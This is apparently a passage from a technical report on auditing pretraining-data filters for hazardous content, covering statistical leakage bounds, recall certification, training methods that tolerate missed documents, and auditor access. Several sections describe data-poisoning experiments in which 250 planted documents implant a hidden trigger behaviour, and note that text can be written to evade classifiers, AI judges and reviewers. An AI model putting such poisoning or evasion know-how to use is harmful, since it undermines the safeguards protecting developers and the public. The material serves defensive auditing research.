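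The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but 100 were too few at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The number of planted documents determined whether the attack worked, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The experiment does not fully support Shilov and colleagues' inference that larger models need increasingly accurate filters, because planted documents differ from missed ones. All 250 planted documents taught the same simple lesson, while 250 missed biology papers would cover many different facts and methods. The attackers also designed their documents to be easy to learn from, whereas a missed paper may mention a dangerous detail only once, in passing.

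The model would also hardly ever see the trigger phrase elsewhere, so clean text did little to counteract the planted documents. Friedrich and colleagues found that for images, however, the share of unsafe examples mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images produced 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. When they cut the number to about 12,000 but kept the share at 1.2%, the output was 21.5% unsafe, not significantly different from 20.6%. The share probably matters because safe images of people counteract unsafe ones as the model learns to draw a person.

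Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the gibberish attack low-stakes in its summary and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The result is still a reason not to assume that a large corpus always dilutes a few bad documents. It applies most directly to missed documents that resemble the planted ones, such as many copies of one distinctive text. A dangerous recipe that appears on 250 websites might be such a case. The experiment gives no estimate of what a model would learn if a filter missed 250 unrelated documents on a broad subject.

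### Training methods that tolerate misses

A developer who can't find all the missed documents can try to limit what the model learns from them, most simply by lowering the filter's threshold. When Rathi and Radford removed a larger share of tokens, sufficiently large models learned less medicine for a given level of other knowledge. Performance on other subjects also fell. They argue that a large model can learn those subjects from the remaining data, so even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer has enough computing power.

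Shilov and colleagues developed a method that changes the training instead of the data. It reserves a small part of the model for target content, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer:

1. When the model trains on a document labelled as a target, the method lets only the reserved part change.
2. When it trains on a document that is confidently labelled as harmless, the method switches the reserved part off.
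3. All other documents, including any missed targets, train the whole model in the usual way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which removes what it has learned.

The method tolerates misses because the reserved part of the model specialises. Once that part has learned some Spanish from labelled stories, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly change it too, so when the developer deletes that part, the model loses most of what it learned from the unlabelled stories.

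In the bilingual experiment, a model trained this way saw 144 million tokens of undiscovered Spanish. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as a standard model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The equivalent exposure is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.7%. For models of this size, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was undiscovered, and it was lower in larger models. With ordinary filtering, the equivalent exposure is always 100%, because the model learns from missed documents as it does from any others.

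The team also simulated classifiers with many combinations of misses and false alarms. Their method kept out more Spanish than filtering did unless recall was perfect, but in most cases the models were worse at English.

The missed stories in this experiment were much like the labelled ones, which probably helped. If the labelled targets were English papers and the missed ones were Korean laboratory manuals, the manuals might not activate the reserved part as strongly. A test with real classification errors, on Wikipedia's biology articles, gave a smaller advantage. The filtered models did as well on biology as a standard model trained with 4% or 5% of the usual computation, and the model with a reserved part did as well as one trained with about 1%. The model with a reserved part also lost general knowledge equivalent to about 5% of the training computation. The largest model tested had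 254 million parameters, and Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi's method takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents that the filter removed. This counteracts some of what the model learns about medicine from the remaining text. At about 1 billion parameters, it took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model up to an unfiltered model's level on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The model's general performance changed little, and its knowledge of biology suffered less than its knowledge of medicine.

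That is a twentyfold increase, but 2 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on, and an attacker could easily collect that much. Glarou and Jaggi's experiment supports the method as protection against retraining, but it doesn't test how well the method tolerates missed documents, because they didn't vary the filter's miss rate.

### The tolerable amount depends on the target

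The acceptable miss rate depends on the kind of content. Finding the last few missed documents will make little difference if the model can learn most of the skill from the rest of the corpus, as it can learn replies to check from ordinary chess games. But when a skill depends on direct examples, as with the ring-closing digits, the small share of documents the classifier missed may supply most of what the model learns about it.

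O'Brien and colleagues also suggest distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from few documents, so filtering can keep a model from learning them. Toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources. They point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to avoid it. The distinction remains a hypothesis, but if it is right, reducing misses matters much more for weapons biology than for toxic language.

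Rathi and Radford warn that the trend towards more effective filtering at larger scale could reverse in very capable models that learn from only a few examples. Their own models were too small to test this.

A developer could try to measure the effect on small models before training a large one. Marosi and Antal did this for six simple language skills, including matching brackets and naming capitals. They measured how reducing the number of relevant examples delayed each skill in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and used the results to predict the delay at 7 billion with fairly small errors. This is harder to do for weapons knowledge, because small models score too poorly on the relevant tests to show any difference between a clean corpus and one with missed documents. A developer would have to use an easier subject as a stand-in and have some reason to think that the model learns both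 in the same way.

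## What level of leakage can an audit rule out?

An audit that finds no target content may still have missed some. By the rule of three, if none of *n* labeled documents contains target content, the upper confidence bound on the elusion rate is 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to 1 billion kept documents and assumes that experts take two minutes per document and charge $100 an hour.

| Labels, with no hits | Smallest leakage ruled out | Cost of reading |
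|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million documents | $3,300 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | $33,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | $330,000 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | $3.3 million |
| 12 million | 250 | $40 million |

A filter must leak much less than the limit to have a good chance of passing. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* examines a legal test that passes a search only if a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. When the test aims to rule out recall below 70%, it fails most searches whose true recall is under 94%. Similarly, an audit with 100,000 labels has an even chance of finding no hits when the true leakage is about 7,000 documents, less than a quarter of the 30,000 it can rule out.

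### Which harmful amounts are within reach

Whether these limits are good enough depends on how much target content it takes to cause harm. The next table converts amounts from earlier experiments and examples into densities and gives the number of clean labels needed to rule out each density. It treats shares of text as shares of documents.

| Amount of target content | Density | Clean labels needed |
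|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images at 1.2% of a training set | 1 in 83 | 250 |
| Unsafe images at 0.6% | 1 in 167 | 500 |
| Biology misses, if recall on the web matched the test set | 1 in 5,200 | 16,000 |
| Rust code at 3% of its usual share | 1 in 15,000 | 45,000 |
| All 20,000 targets in the worked example, with no filter | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 250 planted documents among 1 billion | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |

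An audit can easily rule out that target content makes up a substantial share of the data. In another experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator on a collection with 0.6% unsafe images, and about 18.5% of its output was unsafe, roughly two percentage points more than when the collection had none. Training for twice as long, which doubled the model's exposure to those images, made almost no difference. If the share is what matters, 500 labels are enough to rule out a share of 0.6% in a collection of any size.

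An audit needs more labels to rule out a fixed number of target documents as the corpus grows. Ruling out 250 planted documents takes 1.2 million labels in a pile of 100 million documents and 120 million labels in a pile of 10 billion. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour at every model size they tried, so an audit of a large corpus can't practically rule out such an attack. It also can't rule out a single unusually clear weapons recipe, though a search might find the recipe if the auditor already has a copy.

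The biology figure falls in between. An audit with 16,000 clean labels could show that leakage is below the estimated level at which a 6.9-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing on one test. It would not show that this level is safe for a larger model, because no experiment has measured how much weapons text is harmful for current frontier models.

### Certifying recall from a random sample of targets

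An auditor can also certify recall directly, by randomly sampling true targets from the unfiltered corpus and checking how many the filter flags. If the filter's recall is *t*, it flags all *r* targets in the sample with probability *t^r*. Since 0.95^59 and 0.99^299 are both just under 5%, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95% if the filter flags all targets in a sample of 59, or at least 99% if it flags all targets in a sample of 299.

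The targets must come from reading random documents, not from a search. At a prevalence of 1 in 50,000, finding 59 targets takes about 3 million labels and finding 299 takes about 15 million. At 1%, roughly the prevalence of the biology filter's target, it takes about 5,900 and 29,900 labels.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) develops more flexible stopping rules for legal searches. Reviewers work through a collection in some order and use a random sample of relevant documents, labelled in advance, to decide when they have found enough. They usually stop as soon as recall on the sample reaches the goal, which tends to be too early. For example, with a goal of 50% and a sample of ten, they stop when they find the fifth sample document, and true recall averages only 45%.

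Lewis and colleagues offer two replacements. The Quantile Point Estimate Threshold rule corrects the estimate and requires at most one more sample document than the usual practice, but it gives no confidence level. The Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound rule stops at the *j*-th sample document, where *j* is the smallest number for which

Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) × t^k × (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

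The confidence-bound rule guarantees, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least *t*. For *t* = 80% and a sample of 50, the usual practice stops the review once reviewers have found 40 of the sample documents, the point-estimate rule at 41 and the confidence-bound rule at 45. The guarantee holds for any review order, provided the sample labels are correct.

The researchers note that the rules also work for rankings a classifier produces. A developer could therefore use the confidence-bound rule to set a filter's threshold, lowering it until the filter flags *j* of the *r* sample targets. The developer must choose *r* and *j* in advance and keep the sample out of the classifier's training data. Setting the threshold this way helps only with documents that reach the classifier.

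Larger samples allow some misses, which gives a good filter a better chance of passing. These combinations all certify 95% recall:

| Random targets | Misses allowed | Labels at 1 in 50,000 | Chance of passing at 98% recall | Chance of passing at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 3 million | 30% | 55% |
| 124 | 2 | 6.2 million | 55% | 87% |
| 208 | 5 | 10.4 million | 76% | 98% |

With 59 targets, the developer has to set the threshold low enough to flag all of them, which may mean removing a lot of harmless text. With 208, the developer can leave the five lowest-scoring targets unflagged. Lewis and colleagues saw a similar effect in tests on news articles. For one topic, the most laborious of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 relevant documents as with a sample of 30. They also warn that when a rule allows no misses, a single labelling error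 can have large consequences.

Dimm reduces the number of relevant documents needed by testing in stages. In one version, centred on 90% recall, a search passes if it found all of 25 random relevant documents and fails if it found 20 or fewer. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, then 100, 200 and 400, with new limits at each stage. A search with recall below 85% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing over the whole procedure. If true recall is 95%, the test needs 93 relevant documents on average instead of 400. At a prevalence of 1 in 50,000, however, finding 93 would still take more than 4 million labels.

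### What assumptions buy

All these guarantees rely on random selection and accurate labels. Survey statisticians call this approach design-based estimation. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* contrasts it with model-based estimation, which also relies on a model's predictions about documents nobody has read. In the simplest model-based method, the auditor sums the classifier's probabilities for all the kept documents to estimate the number of misses.

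That method needs no new labels, but it requires well-calibrated probabilities. For example, 1% of the documents that the classifier gives a 1% chance of being targets must be targets. According to the paper, such assumptions rarely hold exactly. With 1 billion kept documents, an average error of one in a million in the probabilities changes the estimate by 1,000 misses, and detecting an error that small would take millions of labels.

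Suppose the filter flagged 19,000 targets, as in the worked example, and an auditor wants to show that at most 1,000 remain among the 1 billion kept documents.

| Assumption | Expert labels needed, if the results are clean |
|---|---|
| None beyond accurate labels | 3 million |
| The lowest-scoring 95% of documents contain no targets | 150,000 |
| An AI judge recognises 90% of the targets that the filter missed | about 3,300 |
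| The filter catches real targets at the same rate as planted ones | 59 planted targets, plus a sample of flagged documents |

The low-score assumption cuts the labeling required by a factor of 20, because the auditor samples only the 50 million documents with higher scores. But the assumption is hard to test. If the auditor labeled another 150,000 documents from the low-scoring group and found no targets, that group could still contain 19,000 of them. A directed search might disprove the assumption with little labeling by finding a few low-scoring targets, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

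The assumption about the AI judge reduces the experts' reading far more. The judge screens 3.3 million random documents, and if it wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000, experts read only about 3,300. If they reject all of those, the upper bound is about 1,000 missed targets. The auditor can test the judge on targets that the filter is known to have missed. If the judge recognises all 29 targets in such a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that it recognises at least 90% of similar documents. But like the known targets used to test reviewers, those 29 may be easier to recognise than the other missed targets.

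The planted-target assumption takes the least work to use and is probably the least safe. An auditor can test it by planting documents from new sources, in other languages and formats, and checking whether the filter catches them equally often. Similar catch rates would make the assumption more plausible, but the test wouldn't cover kinds of document nobody thought to plant.

These assumptions can be worth making, since most developers can't obtain 3 million expert labels. But a developer who relies on any of them should also report the design-based bound. Readers can then see that, in an audit with 10,000 random labels and 59 planted targets, the random labels alone rule out 300,000 misses, while the claim of at most 1,000 misses depends on how closely the planted targets resemble real ones.

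### What invalidates a bound

A developer who repairs a filter needs a fresh audit sample, but repeatedly drawing fresh samples until one passes is itself a problem. Lewis and colleagues describe this in legal searches, where reviewers use a failed sample as new training data, continue the search and draw another sample.

A filter whose leakage is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one audit. If the developer makes five repairs that don't reduce leakage and orders a new audit after each, the filter has a 23% chance of passing at least one. An auditor who expects up to five rounds can allow a 1% risk in each, which raises the bound for a clean sample from 3/*n* to 4.6/*n*. The developer should also disclose the failed rounds.

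Extending a sample until the result looks good causes a similar error. Suppose an auditor reads enough documents to certify the limit with no hits. If there is a hit, the auditor extends the sample to the size that would certify the limit with one hit and, if that test fails, to the size for two. Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing a filter whose leakage is exactly at the limit, but the full sequence has a 9.4% chance. Dimm's procedure avoids this by setting the limits for all the stages together.

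Testing many categories also increases the risk that at least one bound is too low. If an auditor reports separate 95% bounds for 20 categories of target, and the errors are independent, that risk can reach 64%. Using 6/*n* instead of 3/*n* for each category with no targets in the sample brings the overall risk back to 5%. If the sample contains no targets from any category, the ordinary 3/*n* bound applies to all 20 categories combined.

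Clusters and duplicates can make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Documents from one website often sit in the same storage file. If target content fills whole files, finding none in 100 documents from each of 100 files rules out only a rate of 3%, while finding none in 10,000 independently chosen documents would rule out 0.03%. If some documents appear seven times in training, a limit of 3,000 distinct documents could mean 21,000 copies.

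Reviewers' judgments can introduce bias too. Dimm points out that calling one borderline document irrelevant can turn a failure into a pass, and that reviewers may judge differently when nearly everything they read is irrelevant. He recommends sampling from the full collection so that a shift in their standard affects both found and missed documents. A filter auditor could mix flagged documents into the reading queue for the same reason.

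Deliberate evasion does not bias a plain random sample, because the sample ignores the classifier's scores. It does undermine claims that rely on those scores, an AI judge or planted targets, since an attacker can write text that scores low, looks harmless to the judge and resembles none of the targets. Human reviewers can also miss evasive text. The planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, so a reviewer who skimmed only the opening could pass one. Because attackers can add new pages at any time, a bound for one corpus does not apply to the next web crawl.

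### What access an outside auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received access to training data. They have had more access to models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let an evaluation organisation examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. Measuring leakage requires access to the documents themselves:

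1. The developer fixes a complete list of the training documents, including replacements, repeats and text for later training stages, and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of it.
2. The auditor then chooses the random sample, so the developer cannot clean up the chosen documents in advance.
3. The developer supplies the text of those documents exactly as the model receives it.
4. The auditor compares the list with records of the training run, to check that the developer did not train on something else.

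To estimate recall, the auditor also needs a random sample of flagged documents. The audit doesn't require a copy of the corpus or the model's weights. A sample of 100,000 documents is 0.01% of a billion-document corpus, and the auditor can read it on the developer's premises or in a secure computing environment.

An auditor who receives only a sample that the developer chose has to trust the developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) states more generally that auditors can offer only limited assurance below a minimum level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and warns that at the second, auditors still assume that "the company is not actively deceiving them." They would expect to detect major undisclosed training runs only at the third level. A leakage bound needs that stronger kind of check if the developer might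 train on a different corpus from the one audited.

The same work estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Labelling 100,000 documents would cost about as much, so a leakage audit of that size would add substantially to the cost of a general safety audit.

### Testing the trained model instead

Testing the model for the target knowledge takes much less work than reading the corpus, and it is closer to what a developer cares about. O'Brien and colleagues judged their biology filter partly this way. But a low score does not show that the target documents were absent from the training data.

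In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, although the classifiers used for filtering were imperfect and must have missed some medical text. For comparison, they applied RMU, a method that disrupts a model's knowledge of a subject after training. The resulting model predicted medical text substantially worse than the filtered models did, even though RMU removes nothing from the training data. Poor prediction of medical text therefore doesn't show that a model saw little of it in training.

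Further training revealed the difference. The RMU model's predictions improved almost immediately, and at the largest size, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. An auditor could therefore measure how quickly a model relearns a subject as well as how much it appears to know. However, the ratio was only 1.5 for document filtering, and relearning speed can also change for unrelated reasons. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an adjustment to a model's attention parameters that slowed relearning without excluding any data or changing the model's outputs.

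Developers can also suppress knowledge during training, as Glarou and Jaggi do by taking training steps against medical text. Medical documents that their classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data, while the suppression reduces the model's medical knowledge. A low score after such training reflects both effects, so it can't be converted into a number of missed documents.

A high score doesn't prove leakage either, because a model can assemble knowledge from harmless text. The paper on tamper resistance states formally that if a filter removes every harmful document, the model's parameters contain no information about that particular sample of documents, but safe data can still help the model with the harmful task. Later training can also raise the score. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model on data with no known unsafe images, then trained it further on entirely safe photographs,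 and its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

An auditor also can't tell from the outputs which kinds of content got through. In the image collection with 1.2% unsafe content, weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the four-point increase in unsafe output. Planted documents can be even harder to detect. Souly and colleagues' models behaved normally without the trigger, and in the language-switching experiment even a similar-looking phrase usually did not set off the behaviour.

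A developer has reason to run both kinds of test. A high score on weapons questions is a problem even if the corpus is clean, and missed documents may make even a low-scoring model easier to retrain.

### A model audit statement

A published figure means little unless readers know how it was measured. Wei and colleagues make this point about the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation without defining the term. They recommend specifying the measure, the standard for correct labels and the set of content tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on and the changes that would require a new evaluation.

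The following statement is an example for a filter audit, with invented figures. It splits the 5% risk of error equally between the random sample and the test of the reviewers. Allowing for targets that reviewers overlook raises the upper bound on leakage from 30,000 documents to 46,000.

The audit covered the 1 billion distinct documents that the filter kept and the developer used in any stage of training. A document is a target if any passage in it gives practical help in making a biological weapon, under version 3 of the written definition. The auditor set the sample size in advance and drew 100,000 documents independently and at random after the developer had fixed the list. This was the first audit of this version of the filter. Expert reviewers found no targets in the sample, and they recognised 46 of 50 known targets mixed into their reading queue. With 95% confidence, at most 46,000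 target documents remain among the kept documents, or about 320,000 copies if each appears seven times, the most that any document does. This bound assumes that reviewers recognise missed targets as reliably as they recognised the known ones, but it assumes nothing about the classifier's scores. The filter also caught 203 of 208 planted targets. If it catches real targets at the same rate, its recall is at least 95%, again with 95% confidence. Since it flagged an estimated 19,000 real targets, that would mean at most about 1,000 misses. The auditor could not confirm that the planted targets are representative, and without that assumption the audit guarantees recall of only about 29%, even if the estimate of 19,000 is exact. The audit cannot rule out a few hundred documents written to evade the filter, and its results no longer apply if the developer changes the filter, the definition or the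 training documents.
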